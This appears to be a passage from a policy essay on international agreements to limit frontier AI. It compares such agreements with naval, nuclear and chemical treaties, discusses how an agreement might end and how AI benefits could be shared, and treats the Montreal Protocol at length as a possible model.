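AI's military value may be the largest obstacle to an agreement limiting it. A country that can destroy its attacker even after a surprise attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, so it can accept a limit without much fear. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more AI stops being useful. If each improvement promises a further advantage, a fixed ratio like the one for battleships would be hard to agree on and even harder to maintain. If governments became convinced that they could not control the most powerful systems, they might see AI more as American officials saw biological weapons in 1969, when they decided their country was better off without them.

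Restricting AI would mean giving up more civilian value than restricting any of these weapons did. When navies scrapped battleships, civilians lost no useful product. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that civilian and military AI are inseparable, so companies would keep competing for profit even if armed forces agreed to stop. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that wide civilian use does not by itself prevent an agreement. Its members still make pesticides and plastics, and inspectors check only that they do not also make weapons. That approach might suit rules on how armies use AI, but it is poorly suited to limiting capability, because the most capable model is often both the most dangerous and the most valuable product.

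AI also changes much faster than weapons did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The leader can tolerate some risk of cheating if it would have time to respond. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips, so after two years the follower could do the same work in less than six months, even though neither country's models have improved.

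As that time shrinks, the leader has to detect cheating earlier, which takes more monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile when the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

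Gan chose the numbers for illustration, not as forecasts. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman identified as the main obstacle to arms control. A real agreement might therefore fail sooner. The model's logic does suggest that a pause would last longer if it also limited growth in computing power.

This pace makes it important to decide in advance how an agreement should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined arms and environmental treaties, including the Washington treaty, START and the NPT. None specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole agreement could end. They mostly cover what happens if a member wants to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out what developers must achieve before the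 limits are relaxed.

Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time. This would let a country respond if an outsider began to catch up. But it would also give the remaining members little time to react if a member left to race. Japan's two years of notice gave the other navies time to design new battleships, and the United States and Britain began building them in 1937.

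## Collective benefit: what can be shared and what sharing has done

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and several proposals for AI copy that bargain. A country would accept limits on the AI it develops, and in return the leading countries would give it part of what AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses "benefit sharing" to mean any effort to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI.

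For Kemp and colleagues (2019), collective benefit included both sharing benefits and responsible conduct by developers. If a developer prevents a disaster, people in every country are safer, and nobody has to decide who gets that safety. Money and computing power have to be divided, because whatever goes to Kenya can't also go to Peru. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to pursue both aims by combining redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

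### Who should receive what

One reason to share is fairness to the people who bear the risks. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI laboratory, warns that countries outside the AI race are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that AI models get much of their value from centuries of human work, and that sharing profits would be a form of compensation for that work.

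If rich countries owe this money, recipients should not have to earn it. The amount should depend on how much risk or loss a person bears, so a German translator who loses her job to AI would have a claim, as would a farmer in Malawi. Paying people for the training data they contributed would instead send a lot of the money to rich countries, because much of that data is in English.

Another reason to widen the use of AI is that it would do more good. An extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, and nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. This argument favours giving the poorest people whatever helps them most, which may not be AI. For example, a village without electricity would probably gain more from a power line than from a chatbot.

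Sharing can also give states a reason to join an agreement or stay in it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that AI resources and technology could attract states that are not at the forefront of development. For this purpose, the benefits should go to governments whose participation makes the agreement work, such as those that could host large data centres or train capable models, so the United Arab Emirates would come before Chad. The benefits also have to stop if the recipient breaks its promise, as with the transfer that made Anna and Ben more careful in their race.

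Two reasons for sharing benefits, helping the poor and rewarding restraint, can conflict. Suppose a poor country's government secretly hosts a forbidden training run. To deter others, donors should cut off the country's benefits, but its people are still poor and had no part in the decision. Donors could avoid some of this conflict by running aid for the poor separately from rewards for restraint.

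### A promise to share enormous profits

Money is the most flexible thing to share, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any future profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. They would promise this before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of the world's annual economic output.

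| Part of the company's annual profit, as a share of world output | Portion the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion:

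(0.01 × 2,412) + (0.20 × 2,320) = $488 billion

That is just under a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company that had a 1 per cent chance of such success in 2019, the expected cost of the promise was about $650 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Directors have a legal duty to shareholders, but American courts judge a gift by its expected cost when the directors approved it, so an early promise is easier to defend than a late one.

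The clause would require companies to give up only a small share of even very large profits. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe about $9 billion, less than 1 per cent of that profit. AI could put many people out of work long before any company earned enough for the clause to fund much of a safety net.

An alternative is to tax the profits and let elected governments spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but they argue that the clause is easier to start, because it needs only the companies' consent, and that its money could cross borders more easily than tax revenue. Governments' record on foreign aid supports the second point. According to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

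But companies may not keep their promises either. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that they could avoid paying through loopholes or clever accounting. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and planned to give anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. A restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the cap and gave the non-profit a large shareholding instead. Such promises are cheap to make when success looks unlikely, but companies have the most reason to escape them once success looks likely and the expected cost rises.

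A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people in other countries, which would avoid relying on promises. The fund would grow with the industry, so it would have more to pay out when AI caused more disruption. But somebody would first have to pay for the shares, which could fall in value.

### Access, computing power, skills and votes

Dennis and colleagues also examine ways to share AI itself, the resources for building it, and influence over its rules. Donors keep more control over some of these than over others.

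| What donors share | Typical form | Possible condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to models** | Subsidies, lower prices or published weights | Users follow the supplier's rules | The supplier withdraws access, or users do harm |
| **Computing power** | Cloud credits or a shared pool of chips | The provider may check what users run | Recipients lack engineers, data or electricity |
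| **Skills** | Training centres, university partnerships and research grants | Students work in an agreed field | Graduates move abroad |
| **A say in decisions** | Seats and votes in international bodies | The country joins and accepts the rules | Powerful states decide elsewhere |

*Access to models.* *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body that would buy or develop AI systems for people whom companies serve badly. It would work with local businesses and governments to find out what those people need. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does. In January 2025 a standard paid subscription to ChatGPT cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India that August. Such discounts are hard to confine to one country, because users elsewhere can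 disguise their location.

A country that runs its public services on a foreign model also depends on the supplier and the supplier's government. In mid-2026 the Trump administration placed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models. In a commentary that Tanner and colleagues cite, Cameron Kerry argued that the embargo wrecked the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. A model with published weights carries no risk of being cut off in this way, because nobody can take back the copies.

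Governments could pool computing chips as they pooled money for CERN, the European physics laboratory, and let researchers from poorer countries use them. Cloud credits give the donor more control than gifts of chips, because a cloud company can monitor what kind of work a customer does and stop a forbidden training run. But recipients may resent the monitoring, especially if they wanted computing power to become more independent.

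Training people in AI skills helps make a country more independent, provided they stay. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India remained there. Dennis and colleagues conclude that donors need to help create good local jobs as well as courses.

An international body can also give its members a say in decisions. Kemp and colleagues recommended the International Labour Organization as a model. Each country there has two votes for its government, one for its employers and one for its workers. Votes cost donors little money and let recipients influence how donors share other benefits, but they are less useful if the body has nothing to decide. MAGIC's designers wanted to give every member country influence, but also thought security might require selecting the laboratory's staff carefully. Some members might then vote on research that none of their own scientists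 could see.

### What the UN, China and the United States offered in 2026

In February 2026, Guterres asked rich countries and companies for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. Governments ranked capacity-building as their first priority before the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, and at the dialogue Guterres also called for guaranteed access for developing countries. That same month, the ITU set up a commission of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The UN can bring donors together, but it has little money of its own to share.

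At its Shanghai conference in July, China published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and open AI systems, along with examples of AI in use in more than 20 countries. China's openly released models are a more tangible contribution because people can already download and adapt them.

The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in June supporting AI for economic growth. The US Pax Silica grants, worth at most $150 million in total, come from money that Congress set aside for secure technology supply chains. The customs project in Panama may help Panamanian ports, but it also helps American chip companies. Private investment can be much larger. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package of digital projects in Kenya, including a laboratory for local AI developers.

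None of these offers required recipients to limit their own AI development, so they provide no evidence on whether benefit sharing can secure such limits. The best evidence on that question comes from nuclear energy.

### Peaceful nuclear help and the bomb

In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy. The danger of sharing nuclear technology became obvious in 1974, when India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium in the device came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

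Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether India was typical, using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. The link held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists.

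Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that IAEA members that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and treating the waste, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This finding is more awkward for the treaty's supporters because the IAEA also sends the inspectors.

In both studies, cause is hard to separate from effect, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for trained physicists and a research reactor. Some scholars also doubt that help always makes a bomb easier to build. Hymans (2011) argued that civilian cooperation may often hold back developing countries' capacity to make weapons.

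Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied nuclear power stations instead of cooperation agreements and found 28 countries that had stations but never pursued weapons. The table shows a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year between 1954 and 2000.

| | With a power reactor | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting only operating reactors** | 0.17% | 0.25% |
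| **Also counting reactors under construction** | 0.51% | 0.20% |

Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. The percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in roughly 6,200 yearly observations, and just one began in a country with an operating reactor. A second such case would have reversed the comparison in the top row. Miller still found no significant link after allowing for differences such as wealth and military threats, but with so few cases he could easily have missed a moderate one.

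Miller's explanation is that a nuclear power station makes a country easier to watch and to punish. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit the station, which helps intelligence agencies notice a weapons programme. The station also needs a steady supply of fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so sanctions could threaten the others' electricity.

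Miller's results are compatible with Fuhrmann's. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power station. These countries might have gained knowledge from their partners without becoming dependent on imported fuel. Together, the studies suggest that sharing knowledge is riskier for a donor than providing a service it can stop.

AI offers a similar choice. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and close the accounts of those who misuse it. The company loses that control if it gives customers the weights or teaches them how to train such a model. Keeping the model on the company's computers is therefore safest for the donor, but it also leaves the recipient most dependent.

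### Vaccines that came late

COVAX shows what can happen when a sharing scheme doesn't control the supply. The World Health Organization and two vaccine alliances, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for countries at every level of income. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect about a fifth of the population in each participating country.

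COVAX missed that target by more than half and did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had enough money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. Donated doses later made up some of the shortage, but many were close to expiring. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason.

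COVAX failed at its goal of giving countries fair access while vaccines were scarce, but it still did a great deal of good. It delivered nearly 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi estimates that they prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries.

Copying a model is much easier than making a vaccine, but running it for millions of people takes scarce chips. If demand for AI suddenly rose, companies and governments would probably serve their own customers and citizens first, as vaccine producers did. Recipients would be safer with prepaid computing capacity, or capacity in their own country, than with a promise of future access.

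### The common heritage of mankind

Governments also tried to agree on how to divide the profits of deep-sea mining before the industry existed. Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national borders "the common heritage of mankind". The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea put this into practice by creating an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds.

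The convention was unusually demanding. A mining company had to identify two sites of similar value and leave one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. It might also have to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair terms. Rich countries would help pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and the Authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

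President Ronald Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out. Without them, the Authority would have had neither money nor mining companies to license. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the largest economy. Germany, Japan, Britain and France then joined, but the United States still did not.

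Weakening the rules got most rich countries to join, but it has not yet produced any benefits to share. By the end of 2025, no company was mining the international seabed commercially. In April 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to speed up mining licences under American law, outside the International Seabed Authority.

Plans to share AI could meet the same fate as the 1982 rules. The countries with mining technology lost little by staying out, and they used that leverage to remove the terms that would have hurt them most. The leading AI states are in an even stronger position, since their companies already have a product to sell. They are more likely to accept a treaty that funds something they want, as rich countries did when they financed the ozone fund, than one that requires them to hand over technology.

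### Whether sharing spreads danger

Critics object that wider access to advanced AI gives more people the means to do harm. It can also create new competitors, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with more teams is more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from some forms of sharing could outweigh the benefits.

Donors can reduce this risk by choosing what to share. A program that detects crop disease or analyzes chest X-rays is of little use to a terrorist. For more general models, a supplier can keep the weights, limit how much customers can modify the models, and loosen those limits as it learns how people use them. Donors can also pay for internet connections and electricity, which countries need anyway. Cash is safer to share than advanced technology, though a government could spend it on chips.

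Some sharing makes the donor safer. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions because a collision would endanger everyone's spacecraft. AI that detects new epidemics or finds weaknesses in software could similarly benefit both sides, although attackers as well as defenders can use the latter.

The objection therefore applies strongly to publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, but only weakly to most of the aid poor countries need. It is hardest to answer for technology that is both valuable and dangerous. Safeguards on such technology give the donor power over the recipient, which the donor could use for purposes unrelated to safety. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions improved security but left a lasting inequality between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

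### Whether falling prices make sharing unnecessary

Benefits can also spread without a sharing scheme. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes deliberate sharing from the passive spread of AI through markets. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the price of using leading models was falling rapidly, which makes passive spread easier.

In their example, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 17 per cent of average monthly output per person in Ethiopia. If the cost then fell tenfold each year, the same use would take 1.7 per cent after one year and about 0.2 per cent after two. At that rate, a subsidy that took two years to negotiate would arrive after almost everyone with a phone and an internet connection could afford what it paid for.

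But only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and the figure is much lower in rural areas. Cheaper models don't help people who are offline, and they do little for people whose first language the models handle badly. Prices also fall only for a given level of ability. If companies in rich countries keep moving to better and more expensive models, a business in Ethiopia could pay less for AI every year and still fall behind its competitors.

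Low prices also don't compensate people who lose jobs to AI or give governments a say in how companies develop it. The market objection is a good argument against spending much on subsidised subscriptions, but a weak one against cash transfers, rural power lines or votes in international bodies.

Falling prices also make it harder to offer access to AI in exchange for restraint. A government won't accept limits on its AI industry in return for a model that its citizens can download for free. The offer would have to include something scarce, such as large amounts of computing power or early use of the newest models, which donors are most reluctant to share. Dennis and colleagues point out that a leading state could instead create scarcity by restricting exports and then offering to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. Recipients might agree, but they would be making concessions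 to get what they could have bought without the restrictions.

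## The Montreal Protocol measured against all four objectives

Developing countries agreed to give up a group of industrial chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and in return rich countries paid for much of the change. The treaty also restrained rival manufacturers, came to bind every country and clashed with climate policy, so it offers evidence on all four objectives.

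### The chemicals and the companies that made them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that do not burn and are barely toxic. Chemists created the first in 1928 as a refrigerant, and manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foam and air conditioners. By the early 1970s companies were making about 900,000 tonnes a year, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol is not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010).

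CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees their chlorine. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this chlorine would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone layer over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

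A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, had about a quarter of the market. Substitutes would cost more, so a company that switched alone would lose customers to its rivals. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because it saw no market for them while CFCs were legal. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and few countries followed, so American producers feared that Congress would again restrict them and not their foreign competitors. European producers suspected that the Americans wanted a treaty so that they could sell substitutes they had secretly developed.

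The American government risked much less by acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States alone made the cuts, its benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein found that unilateral action was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States. Cooperation was therefore harder between companies than between the richest governments.

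### Coverage: making it costly to stay out

The treaty closed its membership gap partly by restricting trade. Its original rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to list products containing CFCs and then stop importing those from non-members. The list they adopted in 1991 included refrigerators, car air conditioners and spray cans.

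Exports to non-members became less attractive as well. The treaty limits each country's consumption, which it calculates as follows:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of CFCs, imported none and sold 30 tonnes to a non-member. Before 1993, its consumption would have been 70 tonnes. From 1993, exports to non-members were no longer subtracted, so its consumption would have been 100 tonnes, leaving less room under its limit.

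These rules made staying out more costly as membership grew. A hypothetical country saves 4 by continuing to use CFCs and earns 10 a year from exporting refrigerators that contain them.

| Share of its export market inside the treaty | Savings from staying out | Lost exports | Net result of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | −5 |

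The country does better outside the agreement until members account for 40 per cent of its market. Once it joins, other countries lose more by staying out. In Barrett's basic model, by contrast, outsiders gain more with each new member.

South Korea had begun making its own CFCs, but it also exported many refrigerators and cars, and it joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the protocol's limits to protect its exports. Members could credibly threaten trade restrictions because an import ban did little harm to their own producers.

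Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day. By 2009 every UN member had ratified it, which no earlier UN treaty had achieved. Countries joined partly because of trade restrictions, but many small countries used so few CFCs that joining cost them almost nothing, and others joined for the financial help.

### Competition: one timetable for rival producers

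The 1987 text required industrialised members to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from 1989, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Production limits were similar. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

A common timetable meant that a company that cut its output no longer lost those sales to a foreign rival, because the rival's country had to cut too. The limits also made CFCs scarcer and more expensive, so customers became willing to pay for substitutes. A company that delayed its research risked having nothing to sell when CFCs disappeared. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

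Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the treaty had encouraged this research. She compared CFC substitutes with other molecules with similar uses but no connection to ozone, so a general boom in chemical research would have shown up in both groups. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes increased relative to patents on the other molecules. Companies had known of some candidate molecules for years, but much of the work of turning them into products seems to have followed the agreement.

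Members can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without negotiating and ratifying a new agreement. They normally decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised members binds everyone. A company that delayed in the hope of a weaker timetable therefore ran a real risk of getting a stricter one.

### Benefit: more time and a fund

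Developing countries had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer, and many were only beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The treaty gave a ten-year delay to those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. After later revisions, they had until 2010 to stop using CFCs.

China and India thought the delay was not enough and refused to join without money and technology. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, to which industrialised countries contribute. The Fund pays only the extra cost of complying, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages.

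Rich countries have contributed more than $4 billion to the Fund since 1991. That is little compared with the benefits the United States alone expected, and donors were protecting their own citizens as well as helping others. The Fund is strong evidence that countries will pay others to show restraint when the donors gain from it, but much weaker evidence that they would share wealth out of fairness.

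Donors have recently become less generous. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that members agreed on $695 million in November 2026, including $335 million left over from earlier years. This is 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Secretariat called it adequate.

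### Coordination: solving one problem by adding to another

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not destroy ozone in the same way. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. The most common HFC refrigerant warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Cihon and colleagues blame the switch to HFCs on the lack of a central environmental authority.

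The switch to HFCs was still good for the climate at first, because the CFCs they replaced are even stronger greenhouse gases. But HFC consumption grew with demand for cooling. By 2016 it was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Kyoto Protocol counted HFCs towards rich countries' total emissions but set no separate limit on them.

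Kyoto also gave factories in developing countries a reason to make more HCFC-22, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. The factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, and the credits were worth far more than the destruction cost. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

After seven years of negotiation, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 to bring HFCs under the ozone treaty. They chose this treaty over the climate treaties partly because it already controlled production and consumption, which are easier to limit than leaks from millions of appliances.

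| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten hot or fast-growing countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The amendment has 175 of a possible 198 parties. The Ozone Secretariat expected HFC emissions to almost triple between 2020 and 2050 without it. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fall is encouraging but may overstate the treaty's effect, because most developing countries' limits depend on how much they used in 2020–2022, which gave them a reason to buy more in those years.

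The same governments belonged to both the ozone and climate treaties, so they could extend one to fix a problem that neither had handled well. They did not need a central environmental authority. But the correction came 29 years after the original agreement, when HFCs were already widely used in homes and cars.

### Ozone recovery and the illegal CFC-11

World production of CFCs fell from about a million tonnes in 1986 to almost nothing by 2010, apart from exempt uses. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5 per cent of all the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls.

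The ozone layer recovers much more slowly because CFCs remain in the air for decades. The UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, after unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air there cold. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, nonetheless considers recovery on track. One scientist estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

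A newer threat comes from the treaty's exemption for feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found both assumptions badly wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

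The treaty's best-known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used in foam insulation. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, but in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China.

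China inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase, quickly enough to prevent a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Members did not need to impose a formal penalty. Chinese officials already had a law to enforce, and the measurements made the problem difficult to deny.

But scientists took about six years to notice and publish the rise, and they could locate it only because there were monitoring stations nearby. In November 2026 members failed to agree on how to run new stations in poorly monitored regions. Scientists also detect larger HFC-23 emissions in the air than countries report, and the gap remains unexplained.

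### How much of this the treaty caused

A 2009 simulation led by NASA scientists estimated that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if the use of CFCs and similar chemicals had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. This shows the value of controlling the chemicals, but not how much of that value came from the treaty, because some governments would have controlled them anyway.

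*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) argued that the early CFC cuts were largely voluntary. Economic theory predicts that when each country decides how much to contribute to a public good, contributions rise almost linearly with national income. The paper found roughly this pattern in countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s, after allowing for differences such as political freedom. On this view, the Protocol is another example of the selection effect, because the 1987 limits mostly recorded what governments already wanted to do.

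Their data may have created the pattern. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates rather than countries' own reports, and that these estimates overstated the cuts. The estimation method also seemed to produce an artificial link with income. When Wagner repeated the test with the figures countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme, the straight-line pattern disappeared.

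Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that their figures were the right ones for studying strategic decisions, because governments at the time were responding to them. This is a fair point about what governments believed, but the cuts in those figures were still only estimates. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, had already reached the opposite conclusion from Murdoch and Sandler's by comparing expected emissions with and without cooperation.

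Even if Murdoch and Sandler were right about the 1980s, their argument covers only the first and easiest cuts. The treaty later required members to stop using CFCs completely, including poorer countries that had shown no sign of doing so on their own. Developing countries' use rose until the mid-1990s, then fell to almost nothing by their 2010 deadline, with the Fund paying for new equipment. Some of these countries would probably have switched eventually because of cheaper substitutes, but Dugoua's evidence suggests that the treaty helped create those substitutes. The treaty's effect was therefore probably modest at first and much larger later. Its success also fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding that environmental treaties with enforcement do better, though a single case adds little to such thin evidence.

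### What AI has in common with CFCs

Frontier AI most resembles CFCs in having few producers and suppliers. Governments could therefore copy the treaty's trade restrictions by denying chips or customers to developers outside an agreement. These restrictions would work better on a third country than on the two leaders, the United States and China, because both have huge home markets. South Korea, by contrast, needed foreign customers for its refrigerators.

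AI has no ready equivalent of the CFC substitutes. Refrigerators worked about as well with the substitutes, so customers lost little and DuPont could sell the replacements. The closest parallel would be a method that made a model much safer without making it much less useful. If developers had such a method, they might support a common rule requiring it, because rivals could then not gain an advantage by leaving it out. Dugoua's findings give some hope that a rule could encourage developers to look for one, though chemists in 1987 had the advantage of knowing which molecules to try.

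Instruments can also detect CFC-11 by its chemical signature thousands of kilometres from a secret factory, but a secretly trained model leaves no such trace, even if satellites can spot the data centre.

The Montreal Protocol differs most from AI governance in the cost of restraint. By American estimates, the treaty's benefits to the United States were about 170 times its costs, and 65 times even if no other country acted. Governments have no comparable estimate for AI. Developers expect enormous profits from more capable models, and experts disagree widely about the danger. Negotiators in 1987 also faced uncertainty, since scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but giving up CFCs unnecessarily would have cost little.

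AI governance could more easily borrow the Montreal Protocol's procedure for revising its limits. Cihon and colleagues recommend periodic renegotiation and expiry dates to keep AI rules from falling behind the technology. The treaty's members brought the CFC deadline forward by four years in a single meeting, but they needed seven years of talks to add HFCs. If the leading AI supercomputers kept growing at their recent pace, they would become more than 600 times as powerful in seven years.

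## Where the objectives conflict and how to weigh them

The Montreal Protocol advanced all four objectives, partly because giving up CFCs cost its members so little. Restraint in AI would probably cost much more, so governments will more often have to accept less of one objective to get more of another. Most of the difficulty comes from restraining competition, which conflicts with comprehensive coverage when strict rules keep countries from joining. It also conflicts with collective benefit when a limit delays useful products or when sharing AI helps new rivals.

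### The milder conflicts

Coordination and coverage usually help each other. Somebody has to map the existing rules before governments can fill the gaps, and a technical standard becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. The two objectives conflict when governments fill a gap by creating another organisation or treaty. A new treaty on AI surveillance, for example, would overlap with older ones on cybercrime and data protection. Roberts and colleagues would generally improve existing institutions before adding new ones, because new ones could fragment the field further and dilute authority. That order makes sense for ethical principles, which many bodies have already written, but less sense for military cyberattacks, where there are no binding AI rules to coordinate.

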